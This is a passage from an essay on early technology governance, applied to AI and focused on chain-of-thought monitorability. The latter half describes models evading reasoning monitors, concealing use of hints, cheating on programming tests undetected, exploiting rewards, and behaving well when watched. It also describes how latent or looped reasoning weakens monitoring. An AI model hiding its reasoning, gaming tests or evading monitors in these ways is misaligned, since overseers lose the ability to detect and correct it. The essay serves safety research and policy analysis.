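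The main reply is that CTA needs people who can act on what they learn. Britain held public discussions of nanotechnology in the 2000s, and te Kulve and Rip note that the evaluators found no clear link between those discussions and any decision. A workshop of research managers could have more effect, although van Merkerk's participants included people who worked on the technology, and they also rarely acted on what they learned.

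Developers can also decline to take part. Monsanto refused to discuss its genetically modified products with civil society groups, whereas DuPont worked with the campaign group Environmental Defense on the risks of nanomaterials. When the Dutch government opened the planning of a new Rotterdam harbour to the public in 1996, many senior officials and industry representatives held back their comments until the open discussions were over. In a survey, 71% of participants said citizens had little influence on the outcome. The government decided to build the harbour but also agreed to study whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere. Schot thinks this would never have happened without the open discussions.

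Genus and Stirling describe a similar criticism that public engagement in general stays marginal while people make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier. For AI, this could mean that a company consults critics about a model's behaviour after ordering the chips and choosing the training method.

Combining the strategies would help. A company that faces a binding performance standard in three years has a reason to attend a workshop on how to meet it and to buy from a niche supplier that already can. Without that kind of pressure, a protected design may never leave its niche. Denmark's turbines are famous because they left theirs, so they are weak evidence of how often protected designs do. In another Dutch project, meant to spread cleaner technology among companies, the participants increasingly settled for small changes that were easy to adopt, and the more radical designs never appeared.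 An AI design with readable reasoning would face the same problem if buyers outside the protected market cared only about performance and price.

CTA is also neutral about outcomes, which is a problem for anyone who specifically wants safer AI. Schot writes that it aims to give social aspects equal weight in design, and that the participants decide what is desirable as they go. AI companies and their customers might conclude that speed and low cost matter most, while people who took no part, including those an accident would harm, would bear some of the risk. CTA can improve the case for a particular design but can't replace it, because someone still has to raise alignability and keep arguing for it.

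### Keeping up with AI development

The more powerful strategies are slow. The final carbon monoxide standard took effect thirteen years after the Clean Air Act, and Danish firms needed over a decade of building and selling turbines to reach their position in 1990. AI changes faster than that, as ARIA found when it had to rethink its programme within about two years. A workshop takes only a day, plus some months of preparation, but the Dutch evidence suggests that it changes people's thinking more than their actions.

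Schot's encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* concedes that the approach will slow some design processes, but argues that nearly all small design changes would need no negotiation because developers would already have allowed for social concerns in their requirements. For AI, this would mean that developers consult outsiders about a few large choices, such as a move from written to latent reasoning, but not about routine retraining.

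AI companies also have an advantage over carmakers because they train new models often. This gives them frequent chances to use what they have learned, as long as the change doesn't require new chips or a different architecture. The Dutch scientist who couldn't alter a running project might have had his next chance within months at an AI company. Outside critics would need to know when those chances come, and at present the companies decide how much notice to give them. Knowing the timing matters less for a performance requirement, because legislators can announce it years ahead so developers can plan for it. But legislators would then have to choose what to measure before seeing the systems the requirement would apply to, so the information problem would return in the choice of test.

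## Anticipatory governance: preparing to adjust before the effects are known

Supporters of *anticipatory governance* want societies to depend less on early guesses, such as a regulator's choice of a performance test years before it applies. They would set up standing arrangements to track a technology as it develops, discuss it with the public and redirect research already under way. Such arrangements take years to build, so people have to start before they know exactly what they will need them for.

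### Real-time technology assessment

The approach grew out of a proposal for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argued that assessors had usually worked too far from the laboratory. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, but it advised politicians and stood apart from the research it assessed. Guston and Sarewitz wanted social scientists to work with natural scientists from the outset, doing four things at once:

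- *Analogical case studies* look at how people responded to earlier technologies. Scientists developing artificial cells could learn from genetically modified organisms, where the public reacted differently to medical and agricultural uses.
- *Research program mapping* uses publications and interviews to find out who is working on what, and where the gaps are.
- *Communication and early warning* tracks media coverage and public attitudes, including fears.
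- *Technology assessment and choice* brings researchers and members of the public together to discuss scenarios, and records whether the research changes afterwards.

One of their examples is an idea for cleaning polluted air by releasing tiny crystals with pores the right size to trap pollutants. People want cleaner air but might object to breathing in crystals. Researchers who heard this objection early could look for a version that stays inside a filter. Making that change would be much harder once a company had built its business on releasing the crystals.

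Guston and Sarewitz thought preparing to adjust did not require accurate prediction. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. The US Federal Reserve makes slight changes to interest rates and watches what happens. They added that this approach depends on monitoring the system closely.

These analogies offer less reassurance about choosing between AI designs. Planners know what hurricanes do because they have seen many, and a central bank can reverse a rate cut at its next meeting. Someone comparing two AI designs may have seen only one in wide use, and may be unable to switch back after choosing. Close monitoring can replace prediction only where people can still act on what they see, which is much the same condition Collingridge set.

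The proposal included a way to test whether it worked. The assessors would write down a scenario, S, for where a laboratory's research was heading. Scientists and members of the public would discuss it and produce variants, S′ and S″. The assessors would then check whether one of the variants emerged instead of S. This is a stricter test than asking participants whether a workshop changed their thinking, which was the main method in the Dutch evaluations of constructive technology assessment. But researchers change direction for many reasons, so a fair test would also need laboratories that held no discussions.

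Guston and Sarewitz expected two obstacles. Nanotechnology research was already too large for a single assessment, so they suggested pilot projects and thought broad acceptance might take several decades. They also worried that the public rarely takes an interest in a technology before it reaches the market. Public interest is less of an obstacle in AI, since people already use the products. But a delay of several decades is a bigger problem, because AI developers could change designs several times in that time.

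### Several futures instead of one

In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz described technological change as largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston later adopted the phrase for an approach that doesn't rely on prediction. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines it as a broad capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts: foresight, public engagement, and integration, which means doing social and technical research together.

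Foresight here means exploring several plausible futures and asking how people could respond to each. A group doing this for AI might consider one future in which leading models keep reasoning in text, another in which they switch to latent reasoning, and a third in which they still write out their reasoning but the text reveals little about what they are doing. Tools for decoding a model's internal states would be valuable in the second and third. A rule that companies must preserve the written chain of thought would help in the first, but in the third it could give false reassurance. The group can conclude that somebody should develop the tools without knowing which future is coming. It does need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on them, so exploring several futures reduces the need for prediction without removing it.

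Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten built on this work in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They gave *responsible innovation* four dimensions. *Anticipation* is foresight in Guston's sense. *Reflexivity* means researchers and institutions examining their own assumptions and commitments. *Inclusion* means involving the public and other outsiders, and *responsiveness* means changing course in light of what people learn. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), they warn against piecemeal processes that stress some dimensions and neglect others.

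Responsiveness matters most for steering, because an organisation can practise anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion without changing anything. An AI company could publish scenarios, hold seminars on its own motives and consult a citizens' panel, and still train the model it had already planned.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, tested integration by joining an engineering laboratory. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006) had noted that most efforts to influence research happened either "upstream", when funders chose what to support, or "downstream", when regulators dealt with the products. In between, researchers make many small decisions about materials, methods and goals. They called the attempt to influence these decisions *midstream modulation*.

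Fisher spent about three years in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado. Each week he asked researchers the same four questions about their work: what opportunity or problem had come up, what considerations were relevant to it, what the alternatives were, and what might result from each. Repeating the questions let him record how a decision developed and whether a new consideration had changed it.

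A later programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, extended the method to about twenty laboratories in several countries. Doctoral students in the social sciences and humanities typically spent twelve weeks in each. They reported that researchers became more aware of the social side of their decisions and that some changed their experimental designs or safety practices. They also found the conversations could help the science, because a researcher who has to explain a choice to an outsider sometimes notices a better one.

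These studies provide better evidence of changed behaviour than the Dutch workshops, where almost nobody started anything new. One likely reason is that the outsider was present when the decision came up. However, the person who recorded the changes had also prompted them, and laboratories that agree to host a social scientist may be unusually open to suggestions. The studies also do not show that many small changes add up to a different technology; a chemist who switches to a safer solvent, for example, is still making the same material.

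An outsider at an AI company could ask Fisher's questions while a team decides how to reward a coding agent. The team might not have considered scoring the agent's steps as well as its test results, or might have rejected the idea for a reason that no longer holds. This could be an inexpensive way to influence training methods from the inside. It would have less influence on chips or architecture, which managers choose earlier and with far more money at stake. The company would also have to let the outsider see some of its most valuable secrets.

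### The SPICE balloon trial

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British research project on whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. It consisted mostly of modelling and laboratory work, but the engineers also planned an outdoor trial. They would fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk, pump water up a hose and spray it out. This would help them predict how a much larger balloon might behave at 20 kilometres.

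The trial would have released about two bathtubs of water, so it posed almost no direct danger. Critics worried that if it made geoengineering look practical, governments might put less effort into cutting emissions, or somebody might deploy the technology before countries had agreed on rules.

The research councils that funded SPICE therefore made the trial pass a *stage gate*, a review that a project has to satisfy before it can go on to its next stage. Fondazione Bassetti describes how Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten worked alongside the project and helped to base the review on their dimensions of responsible innovation. An independent panel applied five criteria:

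- The team had identified the risks, and they were manageable and acceptable.
- The trial complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team had a plan for communicating clearly what the trial was for.
- The team had described future applications and impacts, and had a way to keep reviewing them.
- The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought.

The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied on the first two criteria but wanted more work on the other three. In September the research councils postponed the trial, and campaign groups called for them to cancel it. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments. He also cited a patent application for the delivery technology, filed by people connected with the project, which had raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The modelling and laboratory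 work continued.

A review limited to safety and legality would probably have let the trial go ahead in 2011. The wider criteria delayed the trial before anyone had built the technology, and during the delay people argued about who would control the technology and who might profit from it.

The review may not have stopped the trial, since Watson gave other reasons for cancelling it. The case also doesn't show that cancelling was right. If people later need to know whether such a system works, they could be worse off without the data the trial would have produced. The favourable accounts also come largely from people who took part, including Macnaghten, who chaired the panel.

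SPICE was easy to hold back because it relied on public money, had no customers and faced no rival about to run the same trial. An AI company that pays for its own training runs does not need a research council's approval. A government could create a similar gate by attaching conditions to public computing facilities or large contracts, and could then ask which other designs the company had considered and why it rejected them. Comparing designs would be harder than the SPICE panel's task of judging one proposed trial, because it would require evidence about the alternatives, which a company has little reason to collect.

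### Incidents, early warnings and simulated futures

Work that applies these ideas to AI deals mostly with uses and general capabilities. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the five elements of the approach taken by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD): guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence includes an AI Incidents Monitor and an expert group that considers possible futures. Agile regulation includes sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. The paper mainly maps existing initiatives without testing whether they work, and it describes many government efforts as still at an early stage.

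Some of this could inform a choice between designs. The OECD's principles include transparency and explainability, which favour a system whose reasoning people can read, but they don't specify how much performance to give up for it. The Incidents Monitor could help more if its records included each system's design, but it draws on news coverage, and reporters rarely know how a developer trained a model. Comparing designs would also require measuring how much each one is used. A design that caused ten incidents would have a lower incident rate than one that caused two if people had used the first a hundred times as much.

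Early-warning indicators are more useful for timing. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a chapter first published in 2021, proposes a way to find milestones that signal larger changes in AI. Researchers ask experts in several fields which milestones might lead to some major event. The experts then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. The milestones that many others depend on are the "canaries", the ones most worth watching.

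Cremer and Whittlestone would ask AI researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day and turn the answers into milestones. Researchers know these limits, and asking about them is meant to avoid asking for forecasts they can't make. They disagree widely about when machines will match humans, and surveys of their guesses don't reveal what would change their minds.

"Artificial Canaries" illustrates the method with harm to democracy from language models and with progress towards human-level AI, but others could apply it to design choices. Suppose experts think that once developers can train latent-reasoning models as cheaply as ordinary ones, such models could match the best text-based systems, companies could sell them at a lower price, and AI agents could start to exchange internal states instead of written messages. The cost of training would then be the canary, or early warning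 sign. When it fell, anyone who wanted to keep reasoning readable would know that time was short, but they still wouldn't know whether the benefits of keeping it readable outweighed the drawbacks.

Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. It depends on experts being right about which advances make others possible, and developers may find a route the experts didn't foresee. The warning may also come only shortly before the event. Text summarisation was one of the abilities they suggested watching in 2021, and within about two years publicly available chatbots were doing it. Miners could use a canary's warning because they already had a way out of the mine, and an early warning about an AI design is likewise useful only if there is a working alternative or a regulator has a rule ready.

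A third method produces evidence about people's behaviour. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose experiments in which participants interact with simulations of technologies that don't exist yet. Researchers vary the simulated technology or the rules around it, randomly assign participants to the different versions and measure how they behave. Rahwan and his colleagues present the method as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma, and imagine what might have happened if psychologists had tested a mock version of social media before real platforms launched.

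Their main example is their own work on driverless cars. From 2016 they asked people whom a car should save if it could not avoid a collision. As citizens, participants wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that protected their passengers. If a government required cars to save as many lives as possible, fewer people might therefore buy driverless cars. A later online experiment collected more than 40 million decisions and found that they differed between cultures. In other experiments, people cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

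People may not behave in a simulation as they would with the real technology. Rahwan and colleagues accept this, noting that people are poor at predicting their feelings even in familiar situations. They hope their experiments will become more relevant as the technology arrives, whereas ordinary experiments tend to become less relevant as the world changes. They believe their studies influenced policy on driverless cars, but concede that such influence is hard to measure because companies and officials seldom disclose the research they relied on.

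Choosing what to simulate also requires forecasting which problems will arise. The collision studies concerned whom a car should save in a crash, a vivid dilemma that cars rarely face. Such experiments would not have prepared regulators for the Cruise case in 2023. California suspended the company after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road and, according to regulators, the company withheld information about it.

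Even so, this method could contribute more directly to a choice between designs than the other two. Researchers could give one group of doctors a simulated assistant that shows its reasoning and another group one that gives only answers. They could plant the same errors in both and count how many each group caught. This would test whether readable reasoning helps people check a system or mostly makes them trust it more. Researchers would still have to study actual models to learn whether a model's text reflects what caused its answer, because in this experiment they would have written the text themselves.

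### Speculation and changing values

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that much early ethical work treats speculation as fact. As de Jong explains his complaint, a writer begins by describing what would happen "if this technology becomes possible", but within a few pages drops the "if" and treats the consequences as a problem that people must solve now. People then spend time on unlikely scenarios and neglect existing problems.

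This warning is fair when applied to paradigm steering. A claim that some design will be safe at far greater capability rests on several assumptions about how the design will develop, and people can easily start treating the design as safe already. The same problem affects the claim that the dominant design will be easy to fix later. Avoiding speculation altogether would mean continuing to rely on that second claim without examining it.

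Nordmann himself accepts that ethics needs some controlled speculation. De Jong adds that even an unlikely scenario can deserve attention if its potential impact is vast. She also describes studying people's existing visions of a technology, which requires less guessing. Researchers can ask who is promoting a vision, what assumptions it rests on, and who would bear the effects without having had a say. In her view, this works best at the earliest stages, and assessing outcomes becomes more useful as a technology matures. For AI designs, studying visions would mean checking whether the people who call a design alignable also sell it or depend on grants to develop it. This would show where to look for independent evidence, but it wouldn't settle whether they are right.

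Another difficulty is that a technology may change the values people use to judge it. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek argued this in *Ethics from Within* (2019), using the example of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera. They studied online comments about the device and found that people were working out what privacy meant to them as they discussed it. Some began to describe privacy in ways that fitted the new situation, such as not having to wonder whether the person opposite was recording. If values shift like this, people can't assess a technology in advance by their current values alone, because its eventual users may have different ones.

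This also complicates the later half of the Collingridge dilemma. Waiting produces more evidence of a technology's effects, but by the time they are clear, people may judge them by standards the technology helped to form. Suppose hospitals spend ten years using AI systems that give no readable reasons. Doctors and patients might stop expecting reasons, and a review would then find few complaints. If the hospitals had used systems that gave readable reasons, the same people might regard an unexplained decision as unacceptable.

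Kudina and Verbeek propose studying values while a technology is being introduced, when people can still compare old expectations with new ones. This is sensible, though people who comment online are not typical of everyone a technology affects. Changing values are also less of a problem for the worst dangers. People may change their minds about privacy or explanations, but hardly anyone will come to approve of a disaster. However, they might get used to handing over more control than they would once have thought safe.

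Foresight can't settle disagreements about goals either. Calling a design "alignable" judges it by its developers' intentions, but other standards are possible. A hospital might want an AI system that reliably follows its policy on which patients to treat first, whereas patients might want one whose decisions they can challenge. The two groups could agree on every forecast and still prefer different designs. Public engagement can reveal such a conflict early, but it doesn't determine who should win, and these methods often don't account for participants' unequal power. The SPICE panel could insist on answers because the research councils could withhold the trial's funding. A citizens' panel on AI designs would need similar power over the companies that build them.

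## What can be known early: the case of readable reasoning

People who want to steer AI design early and people who want to wait disagree first about how much anyone can know while a design is still easy to change. Collingridge thought nobody could know a young technology's effects well enough to justify controlling it. In 2010 Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt, who work on technology assessment, argued in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that assessors can judge a technology's purposes before any effects appear. Much modern research aims at an application from the outset, so assessors can ask early what a technology is for and what its developers hope to achieve.

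Knowing a technology's purpose helps people compare designs. People who knew that tetraethyl lead was meant to stop engine knock could see that alcohol blends could do the same job, but they could not infer what small doses of lead would do over many years. Purposes can also mislead, because users may find new ones, as telephone customers did when they started using the telephone to chat.

A design's structure is also visible early, and readable reasoning is a good test of how useful that knowledge is. In July 2025, a large group of researchers argued for protecting readable reasoning. About fourteen months later, a leading developer released a model that was harder to monitor.

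### What safety writers expected

Safety writers have a poorer record of predicting which AI design would arrive. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered several routes to intelligence far beyond the human level, including AI, computer emulations of human brains and brain-computer interfaces. Bostrom thought AI would probably get there first. Much of his argument concerns a single system that improves itself, possibly very fast, and then pursues whatever final goal it ends up with. In 2019 Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* objected that advanced AI need not be one general agent. Drexler expected developers to build many services for bounded tasks, and thought these could together match a general agent's abilities.

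Today's general-purpose models, which reason at length in writing, don't fit either description well. A single model now does many of the jobs that Drexler gave to separate services, although companies sell it as a service and run many copies on separate tasks. Bostrom was closer on generality, but his analysis didn't focus on a system that learns from people's writing and works through hard problems in ordinary words.

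Both authors were mainly working out what would follow from possible kinds of AI, so it would be unfair to call either book a failed forecast. Two books are also a small sample. But a funder who had used either one to pick a design would probably have picked the wrong one. Bostrom's general warnings have held up better. He described a system that, while weak, behaves well because its makers are watching, which is close to the current worry about models that recognise tests.

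OpenAI also knew about the winning design before outsiders did. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that a research project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023. OpenAI introduced such models to the public in 2024. For about a year, the company therefore faced a much smaller information problem than any outsider who might have wanted to influence its choice.

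### Why transformers write their reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for protecting readable reasoning. Its roughly forty authors, Pachocki among them, include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, who did not write on behalf of their employers. *Monitorability* means how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from a model's reasoning, outputs or internal states. The paper is about monitors that read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block an action or examine it more closely.

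A transformer has a fixed number of processing blocks, or layers, so to carry out a long chain of dependent steps it has to use the text it writes as working memory. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer does one step, and a task needs 100,000 steps that each depend on the one before. Each pass through the layers produces one token and completes at most 100 steps, so the model needs at least 1,000 passes and has to write about 1,000 tokens along the way.

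This shows only that some of the reasoning must pass through text, and a model could in principle use the words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't do this by default, because training on human writing teaches them to use language much as people do. The architecture therefore determines whether the text exists, but whether people can understand it depends on a learned habit that further training could change.

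Models also often write out reasoning when they don't need to. This has helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in their rewards, since some wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" first. Monitoring that relies on this tendency is less secure, because a model that can solve a task without writing anything can also leave out the reasoning that would reveal misbehavior.

Developers usually reward reasoning models for the final result and don't score the reasoning. The reasoning text is therefore under less pressure to look good than the answer is, and may contain a plan that the answer conceals. Ought recommended process-based training in 2022 because it lets people supervise each step. But Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for steps that look right might make its text a less faithful record of how it reached its decision. Steering the field toward process-based training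 in 2022 might therefore have damaged the feature that many safety researchers wanted to protect three years later.

### How readable reasoning could be lost

Korbak and colleagues named four ways in which developers might lose it:

- More reinforcement learning on results could make the text drift away from legible English, because nothing in the reward requires people to understand it.
- Developers could train the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, so that it reflects the model's decisions less well.
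- Training on the answers could affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights usually produce both.
- A new architecture could let models do long reasoning in their internal states, with no need to write it out.

The paper recommended that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a company might keep an earlier version of a model if the later version's reasoning had become harder to read. The paper also recommended that developers consider whether to adopt an architecture without readable reasoning, and explain their decision publicly if they release the model.

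This was mild steering. Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a ban on latent reasoning, and they warned against firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form. They thought it plausible, "though far from clear", that supervising the reasoning could make models much better aligned, and a company that had promised never to supervise it could not use such a method. They also said monitoring should add to other safety research, not replace it, partly because some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

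In January 2026 the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI companies set up to work on safety, recommended much of this as norms for the industry. It recommended publishing tests of monitorability and treating monitorability as a key safety feature. It also recommended that developers, "all else equal", avoid training the chain of thought to look nice and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems. The preference for these architectures would end once tools for reading a model's internal states gave people as much insight as written reasoning does.

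The qualification leaves developers a lot of discretion. They want latent reasoning because it can give the same ability for less computing power, so all else is never equal when they choose it. As a helpful example, the Forum said a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But it did not quantify the gain in capability or the loss of legibility, and it said other considerations could override its recommendations.

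In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of *controllability*, a model's ability to change what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Controllability was low across the leading reasoning models at the time. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning would have trouble hiding a plan from a monitor.

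### Latent reasoning in small models

The 2025 paper assumed that latent reasoning would remove most of the safety benefit. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this in August by comparing four versions of a small language model with about a billion weights. One version answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two were trained to reason in internal states, using methods called CODI and SIM-CoT.

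Each model answered maths problems and common-sense questions with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer was probably 1020. A model counted as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. A monitor saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without it. Some monitors read the text the model produced. Others were *probes*, small classifiers trained on the model's internal numbers.

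The researchers scored each monitor by how often it gave a case of reliance a higher rating than a case without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the average scores on sets of questions that differed from the ones in training:

| Model | Text monitor, maths | Probe, maths | Text monitor, common sense | Probe, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
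| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in text. In maths, written reasoning helped because it contradicted the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on a hint, compared with 4% of other cases. The gap was smaller for common-sense questions (26% and 7%) because a model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer.

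The finding weakens the claim that latent reasoning is always opaque, but it isn't strong evidence that developers can adopt it safely. The model that did no reasoning was about as easy to monitor as the one that wrote out its reasoning, so the test involved little of the long, hidden planning that worried Korbak and colleagues. On unfamiliar common-sense questions, the probe's score for SIM-CoT fell by 0.25, to little better than chance, while its score for written reasoning fell by only 0.05. The researchers also trained their probes on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to catch, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice something nobody thought to look for.

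### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that monitorability had fallen. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text, and inferred that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

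The decline also appeared in tests that did not push the model to evade its monitors. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, the technical safety report that accompanies a release, where OpenAI says that its standard tests showed a decrease. OpenAI presented results for both kinds of test.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This may be a real improvement, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a less readable model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

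Much of the public argument was about Astra's architecture. Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that part of the model uses *looped* layers. A looped transformer passes information through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Studies have found that this can match an ordinary transformer's performance with 50% to 90% less computing power. Academic researchers still described Astra's looping as speculation a month later, but OpenAI staff had replied to the reports by saying the company limited its use of the technique, which comes close to confirming it.

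A looped model still writes a chain of thought, but it does more unseen work between one token and the next. The imaginary 100-layer model needed at least 1,000 tokens for its task. If it went through all its layers twice for each token, the minimum would fall to 500, and with ten loops it would be 100, so the amount of looping matters a great deal. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model.

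Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The Forum's norm was less strict than a red line, and a company could adopt some looping and still claim to have followed it. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face.

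Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Pachocki responded to the criticism by saying that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

### Looped models under test

In October, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether looping itself makes models harder to monitor. It used two openly available Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, because researchers can change the number of loops without retraining them. The default is four loops, and the paper also tested six and eight.

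Most of the tasks supplied the correct answer as a user's guess, and the monitor had to detect whether the model's reasoning showed that it had used the guess. The score accounts for correct answers that don't depend on the guess. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without the guess and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the guess must then be due to the guess. If the monitor flags 30% of all the correct answers given with the guess, the score is 30/50, or 60%.

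When the researchers told the smaller model to conceal its use of the guess, going from four loops to eight lowered its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. The models didn't write less with more loops, and changes in their success rates didn't explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues then compared a different looped model with six ordinary ones of similar size or depth. Without instructions to conceal anything, the looped model scored 81.35% on average, and the others scored between 67.18% and 76.92%. With such instructions, it scored 78.75%, near the top of the range. So looped models aren't necessarily less monitorable than ordinary ones, although these models also differed in their training data and abilities. In September, however, Nick Kuhn and two co-authors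 had found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable in the setting they tested.

The comparison within one model is better controlled than the comparison between models, and it supports the people who were worried. But the logic task had only 50 questions, and eight loops is twice the number the Ouro models normally use. Nobody knows whether results from models of a few billion weights would hold for one like Astra.

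### Causes beyond the architecture

In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines two indirect measures, a model's controllability and its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. The second matters because a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning has to reveal less of it.

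Some architectural changes improved this ability, as critics of looping had feared. So did lower *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity whenever they train a better text predictor, so a rule that protected the ordinary transformer would not have stopped this part of the decline. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could also increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

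Both measures are imperfect. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, a business magazine, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. OpenAI's interests also affect how much weight its findings deserve. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate the general decline, which reflects badly on its products, but critics had blamed it for changing the architecture, so it has a reason to stress other causes.

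Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test of how well models complete reasoning tasks without a chain of thought. Astra's odds of success were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded 20% of the time (odds of one to four), Astra would succeed about 68% of the time. The test doesn't separate the effect of looping from that of general ability.

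The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that this model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch some sabotage attempts.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers may be able to reverse part of the loss. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about what the model does next. For a given prompt, the model produces a group of *n* chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for output *o* and its own chain *z* is

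(1/|*o*|) · [log P(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ P(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where *x* is the prompt and |*o*| is the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 on average across the group, the bracket equals log 4, or about 1.4. If the chain tells a reader nothing about the output, the two probabilities are the same and the reward is zero.

A model could get around the method by developing a code that links its chains of thought to its outputs. To discourage this, the method penalises changes to the outputs that follow from a given chain. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't show the model which monitor to evade.

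In one experiment, the researchers started with a model they had trained to pass programming tests while evading a monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6% of its attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

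In another experiment, they trained an open model with about 120 billion weights to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and legible. The new training method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on a set of difficult science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 23.6%. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), a later summary for the forum LessWrong, reports that the method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not first been made harder to read.

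These results are promising, but the monitor in the programming experiment still missed most of the remaining cheating. The researchers also say that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. The method improves what a model writes, so it would do little for reasoning the model never writes down.

A strict rule against training the chain of thought would have excluded this method. The Forum advised against training the chain of thought for any purpose other than better outputs and actions, and this method has a different purpose. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this kind of drawback when they advised against firm commitments, although they had a different technique in mind.

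### How well the 2025 advice has held up

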